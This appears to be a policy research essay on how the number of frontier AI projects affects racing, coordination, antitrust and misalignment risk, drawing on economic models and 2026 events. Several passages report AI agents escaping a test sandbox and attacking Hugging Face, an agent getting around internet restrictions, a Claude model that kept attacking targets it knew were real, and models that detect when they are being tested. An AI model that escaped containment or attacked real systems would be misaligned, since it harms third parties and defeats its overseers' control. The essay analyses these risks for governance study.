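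| Companies | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

The result is more fragile than it appears from the table. Every company being totally reckless is also always an equilibrium, and Polborn compares only the best equilibrium for each number of companies. He also assumes that the keenest company's desire to win stays the same as the number of companies changes. Suppose there are two companies and α is 3, so the chance of catastrophe is 6.7 percent. If a third company joins that values winning three times as much, the chance under his formula is 15.4 percent. In this model, a new competitor lowers the risk only if it is not much keener to win than the existing companies.

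The two models differ mainly in whether being careful uses up resources. In the 2025 model, companies can tighten or loosen restrictions without spending resources, and a newcomer takes none from the others. In the 2026 model, companies must divide the same chips and people between speed and safety. This seems closer to the real industry, so the 2026 model deserves more weight, but the earlier result is a good reason not to treat "more competitors, more danger" as a law.

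### The price of a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the race between frontier projects during a takeoff. Each project decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. In the model, danger comes both from more capable AI and from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge accumulates and reduces both dangers.

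Slowing down therefore lets people learn more about safety before each level of capability arrives, but it also means the world spends more months living with dangerous systems. Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, V, which is how much one more month of delay lowers the hazard summed over the whole takeoff. If V is 1 percent, that sum falls by 0.01.

Now suppose that N projects move at the same pace and one of them considers finishing a month earlier. It weighs three things:

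- **Extra danger.** The project is one of N sources of danger, so its hurry raises the total hazard by V/N.
- **Earlier income.** Money that comes a month sooner is worth more, by the monthly discount rate r.
- **A better chance at the prize.** The projects compete for commercial leadership. The contest sensitivity, k, measures how much a head start improves a project's odds, and the prize share, p, is the prize as a fraction of everything the projects stand to own. A month's head start is worth k(N − 1)p/N.

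The project stops speeding up when the danger equals the gains, so V/N = r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

A racing project accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least the right-hand side. Under a common rule, all the projects slow down together, so none loses ground and the full V counts. The required reduction is then only r.

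Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and k at 0.075, so a project with a year's head start has about 2.5 times the odds of a given rival. With three projects and a prize share of one half, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule, and most of the hurdle comes from the contest for the prize. An extra project raises the hurdle further because N appears in both parts of the formula. The prize share shrinks a little, because more projects have something of their own to lose, but not enough to offset the increase.

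| Situation | Hurdle (percent a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing projects | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three racing projects | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing projects | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Five racing projects | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Adding a fifth project has no effect because four projects already put as much into capability as the model allows, which leaves them serving no customers. Gan leaves out revenue, which real companies need to pay for their chips, so the rows for four and five projects are the least believable.

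Making a head start less valuable could also slow the race. If it counted half as much towards the prize, the chance of catastrophe with three projects would fall from 75 to 49 percent, slightly further than if one of the three disappeared. A head start might count for less in a market where customers can easily switch to a later, better model.

#### What the numbers depend on

Gan assumes the 75 percent and the 18 months, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chooses k so that three racing projects spend half their computing power on capability. The row for three projects therefore repeats his inputs, and the other rows are the model's predictions from them.

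He also runs the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe for three racing projects. A common rule then lowers the chance to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. The hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. The contest also accounts for less of the gap between racing and a common rule. Removing it first closes 69 percent of that gap, compared with 91 percent in the baseline. These shares depend on whether the contest is removed before or after each project's neglect of the harm it does to others, because the two reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap in the milder case and 65 percent in the baseline.

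The calibration breaks down if the chance of catastrophe is below about 11.8 percent, because three projects would then spend more than half their computing power on capability even with no prize for arriving first. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates aren't conditional on a fast takeoff, so they aren't directly comparable, but the table isn't reliable for readers who think catastrophe is that unlikely.

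Gan's baseline also assumes that five projects at a given pace are exactly as dangerous as one, because it divides the same hazard among them. This isolates the effect of rivalry on speed. If each project instead brings its own fixed hazard, the hurdle peaks at three projects and then falls, so a fourth or fifth competitor can make each project slightly more careful. The total danger still rises with every project Gan adds, up to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong. This version treats the projects' dangers as separate, which may not be accurate.

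#### One project's restraint, shared findings and audits

If one of three projects slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals slow only part of the way, from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, a drop about 27 percent as large as when the rule binds all three.

The number of projects also affects how rivals respond when one project slows down slightly. In Gan's baseline, where the prize is worth three times what each project keeps if it loses, a single rival slows down too. With three projects, the others don't respond, and with four, they become more inclined to hurry. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more optimistic and expect rivals to slow down in response to a convincing commitment. Gan's result suggests that this is more likely when there are few projects.

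In an ideal case, sharing research removes the problem. If every project published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of the progress it made. Projects would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. They would also stay close in capability, which pluralism requires. But real companies publish late and keep some research private. Foreign rivals would also read the findings, which Gan's model leaves out.

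Audits reduce the risk less than a common rule would. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal safety controls, outside auditors and board oversight but doesn't limit speed. Gan tests what might happen if audits led every project to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent. The projects then spend all the rest on capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety spending. If audits instead made safety research more productive, projects would speed up and lose between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. The audits would still make the race considerably safer, about as much as removing one of the three competitors.

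### How people behave in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies racing to develop a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth on, so the average was nine. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and a tie split the prize.

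A player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with how often the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent in different versions. With the 90 percent maximum and a race of average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would earn 6.8 on average. But a player who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe would earn only 5.4.

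Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general willingness to take risks would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

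The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, being ahead was not associated with lower odds. According to the paper, these results are only associations, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

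Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding a third. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas the models are about catastrophes that hit everyone. The copying result is still relevant to pluralism. If companies behave like these players, one careless newcomer could make the others less careful, as in Polborn's model.

### Whether competition rewards safety

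All these models assume that safety slows a company down or weakens its product. In ordinary markets, competition often makes products safer, because buyers avoid a car with bad brakes or a bank that loses their money. AI companies might also compete on safety. A hospital or an airline would pay more for a model that doesn't invent facts, and a company with a reputation for recklessness could lose customers, staff and political support. When there are several projects, journalists and auditors can also compare them and see which is worst.

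Some evidence suggests that companies in a race still spend effort on safety. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Several also released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI's public claim that rivals had weaker guardrails in military work suggests that the company expected to benefit from looking safer.

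None of this shows that buyers or reputation caused the safety effort. Most of the measures are voluntary, and companies might adopt them because executives fear a catastrophe, staff insist, or they hope to avoid regulation. One important buyer, the US military, wanted fewer restrictions. It dropped Anthropic over the company's limits on the use of Claude and signed with OpenAI the same day.

Competition probably rewards the kinds of safety that customers can notice. A company whose model deletes a client's files will hear about it quickly. Misalignment is harder to notice, because a model may behave well until the stakes are high and buyers can't easily check. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them, which makes tests before release less reliable. If a misaligned model causes a catastrophe, the harm also falls on everyone, not just the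 customers who chose it. And if any one project can cause the catastrophe, rewarding careful companies is not enough. Someone also has to restrain the least careful company, which may sell to customers who don't care about safety.

Gan's test of higher safety effort gives a rough idea of how much customer demand for safety could help. If that demand made every project devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe in his baseline would fall by about 21 percentage points, even though the projects would also race harder. That would cancel most of the danger added by having three competitors instead of two. Whether customers would ever demand that much is unknown.

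### What the models leave out

The models' simplifications could skew their results in either direction. In Gan's model, each project chooses one pace and keeps it, so projects cannot watch each other and slow down together, as players in some other models can. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, but a country that merged its own projects might still be racing China.

The largest omission from these models is the danger that one project will dominate, which is why people want several. The models count a race as a success if the AI causes no catastrophe, even if the winning company then dominates everyone else. With a single project, Gan's hurdle becomes r, the same as under a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6 percent. His model therefore favours a monopoly, because it includes no harm from one.

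The model by Armstrong and his co-authors comes closest to including domination. Its enmity parameter measures how much each team dreads a rival's victory, and a team might dread it because the winner could dominate the losers. But the model treats this fear only as a reason for teams to take risks, and doesn't count domination as a harm to the public.

A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Suppose that domination is as bad as a catastrophe and that, if no catastrophe happens, domination follows 40 percent of the time with one project and 10 percent of the time with three. These two figures are invented. In Gan's baseline, the chance of either disaster is then about 44 percent with one project and 78 percent with three, so one project is much better. In his milder case, where three racing projects have a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of either disaster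 is about 42 percent with one project and 33 percent with three, so three projects are better.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it is not obvious that the winner of the race would gain a decisive strategic advantage. If they are right, a single leader would be less dangerous, which weakens the case for keeping several projects. But the race would also be less dangerous if the companies believed them. In Gan's model with three projects, halving the prize share and keeping everything else the same lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, while raising the share by half increases the chance to 81 percent. So companies will race harder if they expect the winner to dominate, even if that expectation is wrong.

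## Whether rivals can slow down together

Racing is the biggest drawback of pluralism, and it might stop if the rivals could agree on a pace. In Gan's model, one project that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. But Gan takes the rule as given and doesn't explain why a developer would keep to it if it suspected the others wouldn't.

### When two firms hold back

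In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would restrain themselves without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face the same hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the hazard can rise as the firm gets further above the threshold.

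A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability grows. Firms that pace each other race to the threshold, then move along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader picks the best moment to stop and wait.

Two comparisons decide whether pacing lasts:

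- **Both race or both pace.** Racing makes each firm faster by 1 − g. Each gains from its own extra progress and loses from its rival's, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than this, both firms do better by racing, and no promise to pace will last.
- **The rival races whatever happens.** A firm that slows to the threshold's speed gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress hurts it either way. It will slow down only if the hazard is higher than this larger amount.

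To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that racing raises a firm's profits by 40 percent a year, that a racing rival lowers them by 30 percent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. (When it rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant figure.)

| Hazard above the threshold | What can last |
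|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | Only racing |
| 5 to 20 percent a year | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 20 percent a year | Pacing, because a firm would slow down even if its rival kept racing |

In the middle row, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that waits for a rival that never stops racing earns 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced. The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so the more the firms take customers from each other, the more cases there are in which pacing depends on the firms trusting each other.

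Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts the other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's blog post, reaches a similar result with a simpler game, in which two sides decide once whether to build superintelligence. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control of its AI and loses D if it doesn't. Building alone stops being worthwhile when the chance of losing control exceeds W / (W + D). That threshold is 10 percent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 percent if the two are equally large. So leaders who agree on the chance of losing control may still disagree about whether to hold back, because they value victory differently.

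Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at 0.9 of full speed instead of half, the limits in the table would fall from 5 and 20 percent to 1 and 4 percent. An agreement might also come too late to work, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause. If the firms are already far above the threshold, the lost growth and continued danger from waiting for safety outweigh the benefits, and they keep racing.

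When pacing holds, the leader often lets its rival catch up, and the two then advance side by side. Pluralism requires rivals to be this close, although closeness has no value in the model.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers use new models internally before they release them, which gives a firm time to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay before a rival can see what a firm has built. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead equal to the delay multiplied by 1 − g. It keeps that lead because both firms move at top speed once the rival responds.

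A delay makes no difference at the extremes, where firms either race or pace anyway. In the middle range, firms pace only if the delay is short enough. With the invented numbers above and a discount rate of 20 percent a year, the formula gives a longest tolerable delay of about 5 months at a hazard of 6 percent a year, 16 months at 8 percent and 28 months at 10 percent. On these numbers, a delay of several months would break an agreement only if the hazard were barely high enough to justify one. With other profit or discount rates, the longest tolerable delay could be much shorter.

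Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. These are outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its staff. One candidate is METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of frontier models. The evaluators would have to tell the rivals what they found, or at least confirm that nobody was cheating.

The result covers only two firms, and the real field has more. In the model, the hazard depends on the most capable firm, so if a third firm raced ahead, the other two would gain almost no safety by pacing. With three firms, each would also have to trust two others instead of one. Gan's earlier finding also suggests that pacing together is harder with more firms, since a rival responds less to one project's restraint when there are more projects.

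Even a successful agreement may weaken with time. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause between two countries, such as the United States and China. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development can catch up faster than it could at the start. In his illustrative example, a country six months behind initially needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 5.7 months two years into the pause. In the same example, the pause is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes any agreement impossible.

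A joint slowdown is harder to enforce when rivals are more evenly matched, which is a problem for pluralism. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Companies in one country may be easier to monitor than two hostile governments, because they answer to the same courts and could admit the same evaluators.

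### Pledges and pauses in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards its models need, and dropped a pledge to pause by itself if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A firm in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model would reason much the same way if it expected its rivals to keep racing.

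In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

That month, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), slowing other development and halting work on its next model, Astra. OpenAI said the training pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic, which had had similar but less severe incidents, said on 31 August it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after an agent got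 around restrictions on its internet access.

These pauses show that a developer will stop while its rivals continue, at least for a few weeks after a frightening incident. But each company was reacting to its own failures and decided for itself when to resume, so the pauses aren't evidence that developers will slow down together.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a joint slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was starting to speed up its own development and that a more capable swarm of misaligned agents could cause a catastrophe. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and that governments then seek a deal with China.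 Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk was more guarded, saying in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. On Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, that could make an agreement on pace harder to trust, because if companies keep developing but release less, each knows less about the others' progress.

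Amodei's plan needed the support of the US and Chinese governments, but neither was keen. According to the blogger Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI.

The White House Accord, which no court can enforce, followed on 29 September. It covers audits but not speed, so a company could double its pace without breaking it. The audits could still help make a later speed limit possible, because auditors who can see unreleased models could check whether companies were keeping to it.

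### What has happened since October

Anthropic has gone further than the Accord. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access to its new models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in but thinks neither has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

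Amodei (2026) announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November and asked for a law. Anthropic has put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model to improve its successors. Safety work is exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

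He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The law would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. But he calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days almost worthless. His *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that, once AI can build its own successors, it would take six more generations to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hoped in September to gain. Even that is an upper limit, because a company could continue other research during each wait. A bill by two members of Congress, Greg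 Casar and Bernie Sanders, would go much further and ban superintelligent AI altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Releases have not slowed much, as the cluster of new flagship models in November showed. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposal, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google since mid-October. It also reports that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it can detect misuse better. A six-week pause is a sizeable sacrifice when the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and Anthropic has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

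A law could give that assurance. Punto Informatico says the new Congress's Democratic majority makes one more likely, but Trump could veto it.

### What competition law allows

Developers who want to slow down together face a legal problem, at least in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as agreements to fix prices, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

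Cooperation on safety itself causes little antitrust trouble. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce competition law, said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Department's antitrust division, has said that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, has said that the two companies and Google don't need one to talk about safety.

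An agreement on pace is riskier. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see it as a pact to restrict output or slow innovation. The 2014 statement gives such an agreement little protection, because it doesn't cover plans for production or strategy. A safety motive may not help either. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work. One expert surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent regulators from trading competition for safety.

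The law is therefore in tension with what Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Pacing holds best when each firm can see its rival's unreleased progress, but competitors should be most careful about exchanging that kind of sensitive information. Embedded evaluators can avoid this problem if they confirm only that a company is within a limit and don't reveal its plans.

Companies might also pace one another without an agreement. In the model, each firm only watches its rival and responds, and American courts don't usually punish companies for behaving alike unless they have agreed to. But public endorsements of a slowdown can look like an agreement. Nine days after Amodei's first essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported an antitrust suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI, at the possible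 expense of paying subscribers. (SpaceXAI is Musk's company xAI.)

There are several proposals for removing the uncertainty:

- **A waiver.** Amodei asked the government for a narrow one, covering certain conversations about safety. According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.
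- **A safe harbour in law.** Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that Congress could adapt existing laws that protect joint research. He counts an agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold among the useful forms of cooperation. Holland & Knight thinks the current protection for joint research is only partial.
- **Official guidance.** The two agencies could say in advance that they will judge safety cooperation by the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Department of Justice whether it would challenge a specific plan.

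Most of the experts who answered the Chamber's survey preferred guidance to an exemption. They noted that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards, and some doubted that Congress would write a good exemption. But guidance doesn't stop private parties from suing. A limit set by Congress on the pace of AI development would avoid this problem, because companies that each obey a law have not agreed with one another to slow down.

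### Whether joint restraint protects incumbents

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, called the combination of new regulation and an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies were asking for barriers to keep competitors out. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that a few companies with shared commercial interests would write the rules (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

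Fudenberg and Koh's model shows when the suspicion would be justified. They assume that a firm gains more from its own progress (α) than it loses from its rival's (β), so the firms slow down only to avoid disaster. If a better AI model mainly took customers from rivals, β would be larger than α. The firms would then profit from a joint slowdown even without any danger, because they could spend less and keep their customers. An outsider who saw only the agreement couldn't tell whether the firms meant to avoid disaster or to increase their profits.

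The effect on smaller developers depends on the type of rule. A limit on the most capable models holds back the leaders and gives others time to catch up, so it could increase the number of independent projects at the frontier. Amodei says the law he proposes would apply only to frontier companies. Expensive audits and licences do more to protect incumbents, because a newcomer would have to pay for them as soon as it reached the frontier. A strict limit on capability would also stop a newcomer from overtaking the leaders with a better idea.

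Linking the limit to an outside measure of safety would make it harder to abuse, since companies would have to speed up again once safety improved, but someone would have to do the measuring. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. This may be the more serious objection for pluralism. An agency that could stop any developer from training a model or using it internally would have power over every frontier project at once, and a president who controlled the agency could use that power against a company that had refused him. Imposing the same fixed waiting period on every project would give officials far less discretion than letting them approve or block each model.

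## Whether more projects mean more chances to lose control

Several projects could be more dangerous than one even if they all followed a common rule and none of them hurried. Each project builds its own systems, any of which might be misaligned. Some people who want a single project argue that every additional developer adds another chance of this.

### How the risk adds up

Suppose each project has a probability p of producing a catastrophically misaligned system, meaning one that escapes human control and does irreversible damage. A project avoids this with probability 1 − p. If the projects' failures are independent, all N of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one fails is

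1 − (1 − p)^N

If each project independently has a 5 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is 5 percent with one project and 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent, with three.

But failures may not be independent. Three backup pumps in one basement all stop if the basement floods, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Similarly, all AI projects might use a training method with the same hidden flaw. If the entire risk came from that flaw, the projects would fail together or not at all, and the risk would stay at 5 percent regardless of the number of projects.

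Now suppose that half of the risk comes from a shared flaw, which has a 2.5 percent chance of ruining every project. To keep each project's total risk at 5 percent, its chance of failing for reasons of its own has to be about 2.56 percent, since 0.975 × 0.9744 = 0.95. The chance that at least one of three projects fails is then 1 − 0.975 × 0.9744³, or 9.8 percent.

| Projects | Independent failures | Half of the risk shared | All of the risk shared |
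|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 7.4% | 5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 9.8% | 5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 14.4% | 5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 24.8% | 5% |

The formula assumes that p stays the same when another project joins, although a newcomer may raise it by making everyone hurry. It also assumes that one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, even if all the others work as intended.

The formula also counts projects rather than the systems that create the danger. If three companies merged and the new project still trained three different systems, there would be nearly as many chances of failure as before. Merging substantially reduces that number only if the new project builds fewer kinds of system.

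### The least careful project

Projects don't all take the same care. Suppose, with invented figures, that two careful projects each have a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe and a careless one has a 15 percent chance. If the failures are independent, the total risk is 18.4 percent. Closing one of the careful projects lowers it only to 16.7 percent, while closing the careless one lowers it to 4 percent. So the total risk depends much more on which project closes than on how many remain.

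Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe. They warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everybody. If three developers each have an independent one-in-five chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

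Rendall and his co-authors also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of them would count as frontier projects today, so the present danger is smaller than that number suggests. But the survey shows that some developers with little interest in safety would like to be at the frontier.

### Whether different companies' models fail together

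In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent by chance.

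After allowing for accuracy, coming from the same company raised agreement between models by only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for anyone counting on differences between frontier projects, since their models are the most accurate.

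The same thing happens when models write software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build, defend and test programs, describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with five independent programs.

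*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. These correlations are less informative than they look, because the paper measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw. The paper's list of possible causes is more useful: the models learn from much the same internet text, developers train them on human feedback in similar ways, and they share a basic design.

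Models can still differ in ways that make them less likely to fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by giving their answers to a compression program. If one model's text helps the program shrink another's, the two probably have similar patterns. Tieman and Markou then counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum possible, the pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 and the least similar scored 0.086, which is about half as high but still above chance. Similarity in the meaning of the answers, which is easier to notice, did not predict shared failure.

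These studies are about ordinary mistakes, and getting a chemistry question wrong is not misalignment. But the data and training methods that probably cause the shared mistakes also shape how a model behaves, so misalignment is unlikely to be entirely independent across projects. It is also unlikely to be perfectly correlated, because the companies' safety efforts differ.

### The incidents of 2026

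In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all got into real organisations' computer systems during security tests run by the same supplier, an Israeli start-up called Irregular. Irregular asks models to attack invented targets in an environment meant to be sealed off, but it had left the environment connected to the internet by mistake. The companies announced the incidents separately over seven weeks, which made them look like four failures. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes all the disclosures as referring to "the same underlying issue".

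Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that because the events came from one badly configured test, they are evidence about the management of a supplier. They would have been evidence about the models if four laboratories had independently lost control of them. In the formula's terms, the cause was close to wholly shared, so counting four independent failures would overestimate how often projects fail on their own.

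The shared mistake doesn't explain everything the models did, however. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the models made the situation worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models responded to signs that their targets were real:

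- **Claude Opus 4.7**, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on attacking.
- **Claude Mythos 5** suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
- **An experimental model**, the newest, concluded that its target was real and stopped.

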